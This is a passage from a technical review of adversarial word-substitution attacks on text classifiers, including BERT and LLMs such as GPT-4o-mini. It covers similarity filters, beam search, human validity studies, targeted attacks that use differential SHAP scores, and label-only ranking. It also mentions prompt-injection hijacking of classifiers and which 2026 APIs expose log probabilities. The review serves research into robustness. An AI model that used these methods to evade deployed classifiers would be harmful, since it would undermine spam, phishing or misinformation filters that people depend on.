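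Hauser and colleagues showed people individual swaps with some surrounding text and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether the meaning was preserved. BAE had the strictest sentence threshold of the four attacks but the lowest average rating, 1.85. TextFooler had the highest, 3.47, still below the neutral score of 4. Still, people were more likely to accept a swap when either kind of similarity was higher.

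The word-level filter seems to matter more than the sentence-level filter. Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's filters to require a similarity of at least 0.90 for words and 0.98 for sentences. The stricter attack succeeded 13.9% of the time on IMDB film reviews. Removing its grammar checker raised the rate to 15.0%, removing the sentence filter raised it to 45.0%, and removing the word filter raised it to 87.1%.

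The way an attack applies a threshold can matter as much as the threshold's value. Hauser and colleagues stopped TextFooler from gradually drifting away from the original text by comparing each new version with that original, and then raised the thresholds. They report success rates as shares of attempted attacks.

| Word threshold | Sentence threshold | Compared with | AG's News | Yelp reviews |
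|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.878 | Previous version | 85.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.878 | Original text | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | Original text | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | Original text | 7.5% | 11.1% |

On AG's News, changing the comparison text alone removed about 70% of the successes. Hauser and colleagues object that Morris and colleagues' strict thresholds also reject many swaps that people would accept, so a low success rate under such filters may understate how many valid adversarial examples exist.

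### Greedy and beam search

Once each word has a list of candidates, the attacker has to choose a combination. TextFooler's ranked search is greedy, keeping only the best altered version at each step. A beam search keeps several, and the number kept is the beam size.

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.90 probability of being positive. Replacing the first word with one synonym lowers this to 0.70, and replacing it with another lowers it to 0.75. A greedy search keeps only the 0.70 version. The attacker then tries synonyms for the second word, and the best one lowers the probability to 0.55 in the 0.70 version but to 0.45 in the 0.75 version. Only the 0.45 result changes the prediction, and the greedy search misses it because it has already discarded the 0.75 version. A beam search of size 2 keeps both versions and finds it, but has to try every synonym for the second word twice.

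LimeAttack uses a beam size of 10. Because it receives only labels, it can't sort the versions by probability and uses their similarity to the original instead. Zhu and colleagues keep a mixture, with a third taken from the most similar versions, a third from the least similar and a third at random. Against BERT on film reviews, with at most 1,000 queries per text, the mixture had a success rate of 39.3%, compared with 35.8% for keeping only the most similar versions and 31.5% for keeping only the least similar.

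A wider search raises the success rate only slightly. Morris and colleagues compared TextFooler's greedy search with a genetic algorithm, which maintains a population of altered texts and recombines them. With TextFooler's own filters, the genetic algorithm raised the success rate from 91.1% to 95.0%, but it used 3,226 queries per text instead of 77. With the strict filters, the rate rose from 10.6% to 12.0%. The choice of filters had a much larger effect, about 80 percentage points with either search.

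A search can succeed only if the permitted candidates include a replacement that works. The importance score measures the effect of removing a word, but the attack replaces it. If "great" supports the positive class, "excellent" probably does too, so the swap achieves little even though "great" has a high score. Other important words, such as the name of a country or a team, may have no synonyms.

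The filters can also remove nearly every candidate. When Hauser and colleagues added a word threshold of 0.5 to BAE, its success rate on AG's News fell from 14.3% to 0.3%, because very few of BERT's proposals passed both filters. Attack algorithms allow for such failures, and the one in *Explain2Attack* (Hossam, Le and colleagues, 2020) returns nothing if it reaches the end of the ranking without success. It checks similarity only when a candidate changes the prediction, so early changes can take the text so far from the original that no later version passes.

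### Checks with human readers

The attacks' developers have mostly reported good results from human checks. Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and altered texts, and the labels agreed for 92% of 100 film reviews. Zhu and colleagues had two judges assess each of 200 film reviews altered by LimeAttack. The judges labelled 81.2% of the originals and 76.7% of the altered texts correctly. With a sample of this size, the 4.5-point gap could be due to chance, but the true drop in accuracy could also be ten points. A small drop is plausible because LimeAttack was limited to changing less than 10% of the words, which is one word in a review of average length.

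In a larger, independent test, Dyrmishi and colleagues showed 378 people film and service reviews of up to 50 words, some altered by one of nine attacks. The participants chose the correct label for 88.8% of the originals and 71.9% of the altered texts. They also judged whether a computer had altered each text. The table shows five of the attacks, including CLARE, which also uses a language model.

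| Texts | Correct label | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

Guessing would give 50% in a two-class task, so BAE and CLARE left readers with little idea of the original label, yet their texts aroused the least suspicion of the five attacks. TextFooler's texts, by contrast, were clumsy but mostly kept their label. However, judges in one setting of *Elephant in the Room* (2020) rated TextFooler's texts as slightly more fluent than the originals.

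Hauser and colleagues were much harsher, estimating that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning. They first measured how often people at least "somewhat agreed" that a single swap kept the meaning, which was 24% of the time for TextFooler. They then assumed that the swaps in a text are independent, so the chance that three swaps are all acceptable is 0.24³, or about 1.4%. Averaging over the number of swaps per text, they estimated that about 4% of TextFooler's successful attacks and 1% of BAE's were valid. The true figures would be higher if good swaps tend to occur in the same texts, but Hauser and colleagues argue that their estimate is generous because people probably judge several changes more severely than one.

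The two studies measured different things, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. A review that mentions a "sappy motorbike" has lost some of its meaning, but a reader may still be able to tell whether the critic liked the film. In other tasks, such a loss matters more. In a test reported in *AdvExpander* (2020), people judging whether two questions meant the same thing were only 71.5% accurate on pairs altered by TextFooler. One of the swaps changed "mechanical engineer" to "mechanised engineer".

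Swapping words can fool a classifier without changing a text's meaning. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes and colleagues (2021) asked people to make such swaps, and they often succeeded. Their texts were no more natural than those of the best algorithms, but producing them took far less computation.

### Changing a single word

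Fewer changes should leave more of the meaning intact, so Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024; published in *Expert Systems* in July 2025) designed an attack that changes only one word in *Single Word Change is All You Need*. They had observed that 17% of TextFooler's successes on AG's News and 49% of those on film reviews changed just one word. The same words also kept recurring. Inserting "online", for example, repeatedly made a classifier label business news as technology news.

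The SP-Attack method starts by finding powerful words to add, whereas the usual procedure starts by finding important words to remove. A word's power, κ, is the share of correctly classified texts whose prediction can be changed by replacing one word with it. SP-Attack takes the 50 words with the highest estimated κ and tries each in every position, which gives up to 2,150 candidates for a 43-word news item. From those that change the prediction, it picks the one with the best combination of similarity and fluency.

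Against BERT, SP-Attack succeeded on 82.7% of correctly classified news items and 93.5% of film reviews. Human judges found that the label was preserved in 87% of the altered news items and 93% of the altered reviews, compared with 80% and 69% for TextFooler. If the judged texts were typical, the attack produced a valid adversarial example for roughly 72% of the news items and 87% of the reviews. This is hard to reconcile with Hauser and colleagues' conclusion that BERT is robust, unless a valid example must preserve the full meaning as well as the label. Judges rated the altered news items only 3.47 out of 5 for similarity on average.

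SP-Attack needs more access than the other attacks described here because it estimates κ from the model's gradients. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues suggest that an insider could compute the list of powerful words and pass it on. Someone with the list would only need to send texts to the classifier and read the predicted labels.

### Must the changes be imperceptible?

Researchers disagree about whether an adversarial example must also look unaltered. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) treats this as necessary and relies on automatic measures because human checks are expensive. An earlier survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), accepts visible errors only if the aim is to make a model more robust. Dyrmishi and colleagues support the requirement for a practical reason. A phishing email or false news story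 must convince a person after passing the classifier, and awkward wording makes that less likely.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, object that this research mixes several purposes. In their view, security research should start from the goals of real attackers, which simple rule-based changes can often meet. Morris and colleagues describe a case in which suspicion doesn't matter. People who download an illegally shared PDF may know that someone has altered its text but don't mind as long as the content is intact.

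Whether an altered text must read naturally depends on who reads it after the classifier has labelled it. Dyrmishi and colleagues agree, since they exempt systems that involve no people from this requirement. The text's correct label must stay the same in either case, but a clumsy text can still be a fair test. A match report with an obvious typo still belongs under Sports, and a classifier that labels it Business is wrong even if every reader notices the typo.

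## Steering the error to a chosen class

Most of the attacks above succeed if the classifier assigns the text to any wrong class. An attacker who wants one particular class can keep the same synonyms and filters but must rank the words differently. Gniewkowski and colleagues rank them by the differential score, using SHAP scores to measure importance.

### The differential score

Let S_A(w) be the importance of the word w for the current class A, and S_B(w) its importance for the target class B. The differential score is

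ΔS(w) = S_A(w) − S_B(w).

The attacker alters the words with the highest values first. If S_B(w) is larger than S_A(w), the word already pushes the prediction towards the target, so the attacker leaves it alone.

In the news item about New York's schools, "state" scores 0.021 for World and −0.019 for Business. The difference of 0.040, about twice its score for World alone, made "state" the best word to replace in an attack from World to Business.

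The second score requires no extra queries, because the classifier returns the probabilities of all classes for each query. With four classes, there are twelve ordered pairs of current class and target class, and one set of queries is enough to compute the rankings for all of them.

### What the score measures

The differential score has a simple interpretation, which follows from the formula for Shapley values. That formula is a weighted sum of the changes in probability that a word causes when it joins a set S of other words. The weights depend on the size of S but not on the class, so we can subtract one sum from the other term by term:

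S_A(i) − S_B(i) = Σ weight(S) · {[p_A(S ∪ {i}) − p_A(S)] − [p_B(S ∪ {i}) − p_B(S)]}.

Let m(S) = p_A(S) − p_B(S), the margin by which A leads B when the text contains only the words in S. The expression in braces is then m(S ∪ {i}) − m(S), so the right-hand side is the Shapley formula applied to m, and the differential score is the word's Shapley value for the margin. The scores of all the words in the text add up to the margin for the full text minus the margin for the empty text. Similarly, subtracting a word's deletion score for B from its deletion score for A gives the fall in the margin when the word is missing.

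With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, so S_B(w) = −S_A(w) and ΔS(w) = 2S_A(w). Doubling all the scores doesn't change their order, so the targeted ranking is the same as the untargeted one.

With more classes, the two rankings are still related. A word's scores for all k classes add up to zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. The average of its differential scores over the k − 1 possible targets is therefore k/(k − 1) times S_A(w), so the untargeted ranking orders words by their average targeted score. For "state", the average over the three possible targets is 0.028. Its score for Business is 0.040 and its average for the other two topics is 0.022, which makes it nearly twice as useful for reaching Business as for reaching the other topics.

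All this assumes that the scores explain probabilities. A Shapley value for a probability can't exceed 1, but the group's published averages for BERT include 2.47 for "industries" in the class Business, so these scores probably explain logits. In that case, the differential score explains the difference between two logits, which is the logarithm of p_A/p_B, instead of the margin. The two-class result may also fail, because the logits of two classes need not change by equal and opposite amounts.

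### When a third class wins

The margin of A over B does not account for the other classes. Suppose a text has probabilities of 0.60 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.15 for C, and the attacker wants B. The table shows the effect of removing each of three words. The gap between B and the most probable other class starts at 0.35, and the last column shows how much it falls with each removal.

| Word removed | A | B | C | Predicted | Differential score | Rise in B | Fall in B's gap |
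|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | A | | | |
| Word 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | C | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Word 2 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.12 | B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Word 3 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.01 | A | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

For word 1, the deletion scores are 0.50 for A and 0.05 for B, so the differential score is 0.45. For word 2, they are 0.18 and −0.21, so the differential score is 0.39. Word 1 therefore ranks first, even though removing it changes the prediction to C and only removing word 2 changes it to B. Removing word 1 does reduce A's lead over B more, but most of the probability that A loses goes to C, and B also loses a little.

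An attacker can avoid this error by scoring the gap directly:

g = max p_k − p_B,

where the maximum runs over all classes except B. The text lands in B when g falls below zero. Ranking the words by how much their removal lowers g puts word 2 first and word 1 last. This takes no more queries, but g isn't a difference between two fixed classes, so the attacker can't compute the new score by subtracting one class's importance from another's.

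In *Don't Search for a Search Method*, Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021) used the untargeted counterpart of this measure, the correct class's lead over its strongest rival on a logarithmic scale. They found no difference between attacks that minimised this lead and attacks that minimised only the correct class's probability. Which class gains the probability that the correct one loses hardly matters in an untargeted attack, but it can decide whether a targeted attack succeeds, as in the example.

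The harm from a wrong ranking also depends on the search. If the attacker keeps every change that lowers A, the change to word 1 stays in the text and C becomes the class B has to beat. If the attacker keeps only changes that bring B closer to being the predicted class, the search uses a few queries on word 1 and moves on to word 2. The three-class problem is also easy to recognise by adding a word's scores for the two classes. For word 1 the sum is 0.55, so removing it gives 0.55 to the remaining class. For "state" the sum is only 0.002, so the word mainly shifts probability between World and Business.

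### An ancestor from image recognition

The idea of choosing changes by their effect on both the target and the other classes is older than these attacks on text. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, introduced it for images. They computed how a small change in each pixel would affect each class, which requires the network's weights. A pixel qualified for brightening only if this would raise the target class t and would not raise the total of all the other classes. Its score was the product of the two effects:

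S(i) = (∂F_t/∂x_i) · |Σ ∂F_j/∂x_i|,

where F_j is the output for class j, x_i is the pixel's brightness, and the sum runs over all classes except t. A second version of the formula finds pixels to darken.

Few single pixels met both conditions, so the algorithm chose pixels in pairs, where one could make up for a small flaw in the other. It recomputed the scores after each pair. On handwritten digits, Papernot and colleagues could make the classifier label any digit as any other 97.10% of the time, changing an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784.

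Removing a word is roughly like darkening a pixel, so the same rule can be applied to the three-class example. Word 1 scores zero because removing it lowers the target class. This corrects the differential score's mistake, but the rule has another flaw. When the outputs are probabilities, the other classes' total fall equals the target's rise, so the product is the square of that rise. The rule therefore ranks word 3 first, because removing it raises B the most, by 0.22. But A still wins, because most of B's gain comes from C.

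The methods also differ after the ranking. An attacker can change a pixel slightly in the direction that the scores indicate, but a word has no such direction, so the attacker can only replace it with another word.

### Removing a word and replacing it

A high score for removing a word doesn't guarantee that replacing it will work, and the margin shows why. Let X′ be the text in which a synonym replaces w, and let m again be the margin of A over B. The fall in the margin is

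m(X) − m(X′) = [m(X) − m(X∖w)] − [m(X′) − m(X∖w)].

The first bracket is the deletion-based differential score of w. The second is the synonym's contribution to A's lead, which the ranking does not measure. Suppose one word has a differential score of 0.30 and its only synonym contributes 0.28. The swap lowers the margin by just 0.02. Another word has a score of 0.10, but its synonym is more typical of class B, so it contributes −0.15. That swap lowers the margin by 0.25, although the word ranks lower.

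Replacing "state" with "commonwealth" changed GPT-4o-mini's prediction even though the differential score was only 0.040. One possible reason is that the model was almost undecided between World and Business. The score is also probably an average over other texts, so "state" may have mattered more in this item. Or "commonwealth" may itself have pushed the item towards Business.

PWWS tries each word's synonyms before it ranks the words. Yoo and colleagues report that this ranking led to significantly more successful attacks than ranking by deletion, but in 8 of 15 experiments it used more queries than a greedy search over all the words. Berger and colleagues compared the two rankings on film reviews with no limits on similarity, and almost every attack succeeded. Ranking by deletion took 148 queries and changed 16.4% of the words, while the PWWS ranking took 894 queries and changed 10.0%.

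Those attacks were untargeted. The choice of replacement words probably matters more in a targeted attack, since moving a World item to an unrelated class such as Sports requires words that add evidence for Sports. Gniewkowski and colleagues choose which words to change based on the target, but they draw the replacements from the same synonym lists for every target.

### The 2023 attack

The targeted attack extends the untargeted one in *Do Not Trust Me* (2023), an earlier paper from the same group. Gniewkowski's doctoral thesis, *Rigorous Evaluation* (2025), describes both in full. The classifiers in the 2023 paper were BERT-type models for English and Polish. The attacker set aside a tenth of each test set, computed SHAP scores for the words in those texts, and averaged the scores for each class. The attacker then used the resulting single ranking for all the other texts.

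The attack replaced an important word with a synonym, deleted random letters from it, or deleted the whole word. It left the names of people, places and organisations unchanged. An altered text counted as a success only if its sentence similarity to the original was at least 95%. The table shows the success rates in percent. TextBugger, one of the two attacks used for comparison, combines misspellings with word swaps.

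| Dataset (classes) | TextFooler | TextBugger | Synonyms | Letters deleted | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News (4) | 16.68 | 17.46 | 2.27 | 4.25 | 2.99 |
| Polish Wikipedia (34) | 0.34 | 2.56 | 2.94 | 9.45 | 10.80 |
| IMDB film reviews (2) | 4.33 | 4.39 | 4.28 | 11.89 | 12.22 |
| Polish sentiment (2) | 1.34 | 1.75 | 1.13 | 5.25 | 4.02 |
| Enron emails (2) | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 1.50 | 1.33 |

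Gniewkowski concludes that the method finds more adversarial examples than the existing tools on most datasets. This is true of the versions that delete letters or words. The version that substitutes synonyms, which is the closest match to TextFooler, was ahead only on Polish Wikipedia. The advantage elsewhere therefore seems to come more from the type of edit than from the explanations.

On AG's News, part of the deficit comes from leaving names unchanged. Just over half of TextFooler's successes involved a changed name, and names of places and nationalities were among the strongest evidence for World. Without those cases, TextFooler would still have succeeded on about 8% of the texts. The letter-deleting version's success rate fell from 4.25% to 3.89% when it was allowed to alter names. Gniewkowski explains that most names are missing from WordNet, but deleting letters doesn't require WordNet.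 A likelier reason is that the names in a new text seldom appear in a ranking computed from other texts.

Seventy people also compared original and altered news items, giving 723 judgements. They judged that the meaning had changed in 47% of the items altered with synonyms, 38% of those altered by deleting letters and 54% of those altered by deleting words. The figures were 43% for TextFooler and 24% for TextBugger. So a sentence similarity of 95% didn't ensure that readers saw the same meaning, and the success rates in the table overstate the number of valid adversarial examples.

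### One ranking for all texts or one for each

An averaged ranking saves queries if the attacker has many texts to alter. In the 2025 study, the ranking for AG's News came from 100 texts. If SHAP uses 500 altered copies of each, the ranking takes 50,000 queries. Ranking each text separately by deletion takes 39 queries per text, so the averaged ranking uses fewer queries only after about 1,280 texts.

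Averaging also discards context. The word "state" means different things in "state schools" and "the state of the market", but it gets the same average score in both. Many words in a new text won't have a score, because 100 news items contain only about 3,800 words including repetitions. Others have a score based on one or two occurrences. In the 2023 ranking for Science/Technology, which used 760 texts, the two highest-scoring words were "movie" and "foxes".

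The 2025 study partly tests how much this matters. Gniewkowski and colleagues attacked both new texts and the texts from which they had computed the ranking. These attacks were untargeted, and the ranking was still an average, but for the second group that average included the importance of each word in the text under attack.

| Model and edit | AG's News, ranking texts | AG's News, new texts | Polish, ranking texts | Polish, new texts |
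|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat, synonyms | 10 of 100 | 7.44% | 3 of 40 | 0 of 358 |
| OpenChat, letters | 10 of 100 | 7.85% | 5 of 40 | 1 of 358 |
| GPT-4o-mini, synonyms | 11 of 100 | 7.65% | 2 of 40 | 1 of 358 |
| GPT-4o-mini, letters | 13 of 100 | 7.69% | 5 of 40 | 3 of 358 |

The differences on AG's News are small enough to be due to chance, but those on the Polish articles are much larger. Deleting letters changed GPT-4o-mini's prediction for 12.5% of the ranking texts but for less than 1% of the new ones. The averaged ranking probably missed many of the words that mattered in the new articles, which had 186 words on average. High confidence alone can't explain why the new texts were so resistant, because the models were presumably about as confident on the ranking texts.

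The Polish figures suggest that per-text scores could improve the attack considerably. Gniewkowski and colleagues expect only a slight improvement but haven't tested it. The thesis goes further than the paper by attributing the weak results on AG's News partly to averaged scores that misrepresent a word's influence in individual texts.

### The 2025 targeted experiments

For the targeted attack, Gniewkowski and colleagues used AG's News and a smaller set of Polish Wikipedia articles in four classes. They attacked a trained BERT classifier and two language models, OpenChat and GPT-4o-mini, that received only a prompt. All three were 99% accurate on the Polish articles.

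The attacker either replaced words with synonyms or deleted random letters from them. Each synonym had to be at least 65% similar to the original word, and each altered text at least 95% similar to the original text. The paper gives the probability of deleting a letter as 0.4%. At that rate, a seven-letter word would stay intact 97% of the time, so the figure is probably a misprint for 0.4 (40%).

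In all the targeted results, the attacker tried to move texts from a single class, A, to B, C or D. The untargeted figures, included for comparison, show how often an attack with the ordinary ranking moved texts into each of these classes without aiming for it. The table gives both as percentages of about 1,710 news items, with the targeted figure first.

| Model and edit | A → B | A → C | A → D | Mean |
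|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, synonyms | 2.28 / 0.94 | 2.34 / 0.76 | 2.40 / 0.53 | 2.34 / 0.74 |
| BERT, letters | 2.75 / 1.46 | 3.45 / 1.58 | 2.75 / 0.70 | 2.98 / 1.25 |
| OpenChat, synonyms | 2.75 / 3.74 | 2.57 / 2.87 | 2.51 / 1.35 | 2.61 / 2.65 |
| OpenChat, letters | 3.10 / 4.33 | 3.10 / 3.04 | 3.27 / 1.64 | 3.16 / 3.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini, synonyms | 3.10 / 3.16 | 3.04 / 3.22 | 2.98 / 1.17 | 3.04 / 2.52 |
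| GPT-4o-mini, letters | 2.92 / 4.09 | 3.39 / 3.10 | 3.27 / 1.46 | 3.19 / 2.88 |

Each Polish class has only about 90 test texts, so one text changes the success rate by 1.11 percentage points. Counts are therefore clearer than percentages, and the next table gives the total successes for the three targets out of about 270 attempts, again with the targeted figure first.

| Model | Synonyms | Letters |
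|---|---|---|
| BERT | 8 / 1 (2.96% / 0.37%) | 20 / 2 (7.41% / 0.74%) |
| OpenChat | 1 / 0 (0.37% / 0%) | 2 / 0 (0.74% / 0%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

### Does targeting work better?

An untargeted attack must succeed at least as often as a targeted attack that tries the same edits, because any text assigned to the chosen wrong class is also misclassified. Gniewkowski and colleagues' conclusion that targeted attacks are more effective than untargeted ones therefore can't be a general rule if taken literally. With synonyms, the untargeted attack made GPT-4o-mini misclassify 7.65% of all test items, while the targeted attack reached the chosen class for 3.04% of the items in class A. It is more useful to compare how often the differential ranking reaches a given class with how often the ordinary ranking reaches it by accident.

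For BERT, targeted successes outnumbered accidental ones for every target and with both kinds of edit. On AG's News with synonyms, the targeted attack succeeded 120 times in 5,130 attempts, compared with 38 accidental successes. The ratio was even larger on the Polish articles, but the numbers were small.

The evidence is much weaker for the two language models. With synonyms on AG's News, attacks on OpenChat had 134 targeted and 136 accidental successes, so targeting made no difference on average. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini had 156 and 129, a difference that could be due to chance. The Polish tests produced three targeted successes against OpenChat and none against GPT-4o-mini, too few for a comparison.

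Steering seems to help most with a class that untargeted errors seldom reach, a pattern the averages don't show. The targeted attack did better in 12 of the 18 comparisons on AG's News and the untargeted attack in the other 6. All six involve the language models, and four have B as the target. For GPT-4o-mini with synonyms, the targeted attack produced about as many errors in B and C as the untargeted one (105 compared with 109), but 51 in D instead of 20.

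Gniewkowski and colleagues report that the method fell short of their expectations only for A → B on AG's News, probably because the two classes are far apart. But in the table, the untargeted attack on OpenChat reached B more often than any other class. On GPT-4o-mini, it reached B nearly as often as C with synonyms, and more often than C with letters. If the classes were unusually far apart, untargeted errors should rarely land in B. With synonyms, the untargeted attack also did better on A → C for both language models. A simpler explanation is that the untargeted attack's ranking already led to B and C, so the differential score could improve little.

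With synonyms, the ordinary attack on BERT moved at most 38 texts from A to any wrong class, but the attack aimed at B moved 39 to B alone, and the attacks aimed at C and D moved 40 and 41. Either the ordinary ranking missed many edits that worked, or the attacks differed in something besides the ranking. The second explanation is plausible, because the overall untargeted results for BERT come from the 2023 study, whose ranking for AG's News used 760 texts instead of 100. If the untargeted figures by class come from the same runs, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the differential score.

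The stopping rule could also matter, because an untargeted search that ends at the first error may stop at C and never try the edit that would have produced B, whereas a search aimed at B would continue. The algorithm in Gniewkowski's thesis collects every successful version of a text, which would avoid this problem, but the paper doesn't specify whether the class-by-class counts include all of them.

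Finally, three pairs are only a quarter of the twelve possible in a four-class task, and the starting class can greatly affect how easy a text is to attack. Deleting letters from Polish articles made BERT misclassify about 39 of the 358 test texts, including only two of the roughly 90 from class A, so the other classes must have been much easier to attack.

The attack failed on at least 96% of the news items for every model and target, so the results support a more modest claim than the thesis's statement that an attacker can force a change from class A to class B with few edits. The differential ranking probably helped to steer BERT's errors to the chosen class. It gave at most a small advantage on average against the language models, and a clear one only for class D.

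### Is the ranking responsible?

A random-order control would show how much the explanations contribute. The attacker would change the same number of words, using the same synonyms and filters, but choose the words at random. Neither the 2025 paper nor the thesis includes this control.

The closest comparison is in the thesis, which covers the untargeted synonym attack against BERT on AG's News with and without the SHAP ranking. Without the ranking, the attack took 333 minutes and succeeded on 9.13% of the texts. With it, the attack took 128 minutes but succeeded on only 2.27%. The attack therefore found about one and a half times as many successful examples per minute without the ranking.

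The version without the ranking also tried many more replacements, so this comparison doesn't show that the ranking is worse than chance. It does contradict the paper's statement that the explanation-guided search achieves similar success with far fewer queries, at least for BERT on this dataset. The paper says brute force can produce up to 500 times as many candidates to test, but it reports no query counts for either method. A full count would also have to include the queries for the SHAP scores. Running times are a poor substitute for query counts, because the thesis gives TextFooler's time on AG's News as 660 minutes in one table and 330 in another.

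Other studies have run the missing control, random word order, for untargeted attacks, and the results depend on how strict the similarity limits are. Berger and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier of film reviews. Under strict limits, the deletion ranking succeeded 17.0% of the time with 30.2 queries, and random order succeeded 16.8% of the time with 12.5 queries. Without the limits, both succeeded on more than 99% of the reviews, but random order used 173 queries and changed 20.2% of the words, compared with 148 queries and 16.4% for the deletion ranking.

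Berger and colleagues attribute the first result to the small number of permitted replacements. They required a word similarity of at least 0.9, and the average word in their embedding has only 0.72 neighbours that close. Gniewkowski and colleagues set a lower word threshold but required a sentence similarity of 95%, which may also have left them with few candidates. If so, random order might have done about as well in their experiments.

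By contrast, *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) found that random order reduced the number of queries but produced worse adversarial examples. None of these tests had a chosen target class. A ranking could matter more in a targeted attack, where fewer combinations of words lead to success. An early survey, *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), described targeted attacks on text as taking more resources than untargeted ones, so the lack of query counts matters more.

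### Tests on newer models

No published study appears to have tested differential scores on 2026 models. Two studies from November 2026 measure targeted errors, but their attackers don't alter a text's important words.

In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026), the attacker adds a note to a news item to make the model choose a particular topic. In the main run, the five systems tested correctly classified 85.5% to 88.0% of the unaltered AG's News items. For each article, the researchers drew the target at random from the three wrong topics. This design is not restricted to a single starting class, but the attack adds instructions and leaves the article's own words unchanged.

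*Antares-Smaug* (2026) considers attackers who can write part of the text, change an option's description, add an option or change how characters are encoded. It counts a targeted attack as successful if the model's top choice is the attacker's option, and an untargeted attack as successful if a correct answer becomes wrong. It calculates both success rates only over items the model classified correctly before the attack. With this denominator, the 3.04% for GPT-4o-mini on AG's News would be about 3.6% if the model's accuracy on class A matched its overall accuracy of 85%.

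*SEP-Attack* (2026) alters the text of news items and reviews. For its tests on language models, it reports overall success rates, not rates for a chosen class. The models tested, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5, are older than GPT-4o-mini.

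## Ranking words when the model returns only a label

With label-only access, the deletion score is 1 if removing the word changes the predicted class and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a classifier gives a 38-word news item a probability of 0.90 for World, and removing the most important word lowers this to 0.70. An attacker who sees probabilities can tell from the drop that this is the best word to change, but one who sees only labels receives "World" for the original item and after every deletion, so the 38 deletion queries produce no ranking.

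If the classifier is a language model that picks its answers at random in proportion to their probabilities, the attacker could estimate those probabilities by repeating the query and counting how often each label comes back. Telling a probability of 0.95 from one of 0.90, with a gap of twice the standard error, takes about 220 answers for each version of the text. Ranking 38 words by deletion would then take about 8,600 queries instead of 39.

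### What commercial models return in 2026

The 2025 attack on GPT-4o-mini relied on log probabilities from OpenAI's interface. Newer models offer them less often. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the log-probability settings from a request unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have the "none" option, so they return only text. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so they may still return log probabilities when they answer without reasoning first. Access may also depend on the format of the answer. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports that GPT-5.1 returned log probabilities for free text but an empty list when the request forced the answer into a fixed structure, as a classification service might.

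Anthropic lets developers call its Claude models through an interface modelled on OpenAI's. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page lists that interface's log-probability settings as ignored. The page directs developers to Anthropic's own interface for several other missing features, but mentions no such alternative for log probabilities.

Google added log probabilities to Gemini models, then dropped them from later models within about a year. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced the feature on Google's cloud platform in July 2025. When J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked on Google's developer forum whether its absence was a bug, someone who appears to be Google staff replied that it was intended behaviour for all 3.X models. The reply doesn't cover Gemini 4.

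Score access is therefore realistic in 2026 mainly for some of the cheaper commercial models and for models with downloadable weights, whose operators can get log probabilities from standard serving software. But the attacker is usually not the operator. A company that sorts news with GPT-6 Luna may show its users only the topic, whatever OpenAI returns to it. Asking the model to state its confidence, the approach named in the title of *Confidence Elicitation* (2025), helps only if the service passes the attacker's question to the model and returns the answer.

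### LimeAttack

In LimeAttack, Zhu and colleagues remove several words at once to get the label to change. For a text of n words, the attacker makes n copies, each with a random selection of words masked, and records the label of each copy. The attacker then fits LIME's weighted linear model to the labels instead of probabilities and ranks the words by their coefficients. LimeAttack leaves out stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of").

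The review that calls a film both "dull" and "tedious" shows why this can work. Suppose the classifier labels it negative as long as at least one of the two words remains, so both have a deletion score of 0. If each copy omits each word with probability one half, a quarter of the copies lack both words and are labeled positive. Let the response be 1 if a copy keeps the original label and 0 otherwise. Copies with "dull" always keep the label, while only half of those without "dull" do. With many equally weighted copies, the coefficient of "dull" is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. "Tedious" gets the same value, and all other words get 0.

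However, LimeAttack makes few copies. An 18-word review gets 18, which is too few to determine the 19 coefficients (one per word plus the constant), and only four or five of those copies would change class in this example. The result therefore depends heavily on the penalty, which counts non-zero coefficients and so favours rankings based on a few words. If every copy keeps the original label, the constant alone fits the data and the attacker learns nothing.

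LimeAttack makes few copies because Zhu and colleagues allow only 100 queries per text, including those used for the ranking. After 18 masked copies, the attacker has 82 queries left. If each word has the maximum of 50 candidate synonyms, that is enough to try all the synonyms for one word and about two thirds of those for the next. A 43-word news item takes 43 copies, and the remaining 57 queries barely cover more than one word. Questions from Yahoo Answers average 151 words, so one copy per word would exceed the limit before the attacker tried any synonyms. LimeAttack must therefore use fewer copies there than its stated rule requires.

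After ranking the words, LimeAttack uses the beam search that sorts altered versions by similarity. It counts an attack as successful if the label changes to any wrong class and less than 10% of the words differ from the original.

### Results with 100 queries

The table compares LimeAttack's success rates against BERT with those of the best of four rival label-only attacks.

| Dataset (classes) | LimeAttack | Best rival |
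|---|---|---|
| MR film reviews (2) | 29.2% | 27.0% (TextHoaxer) |
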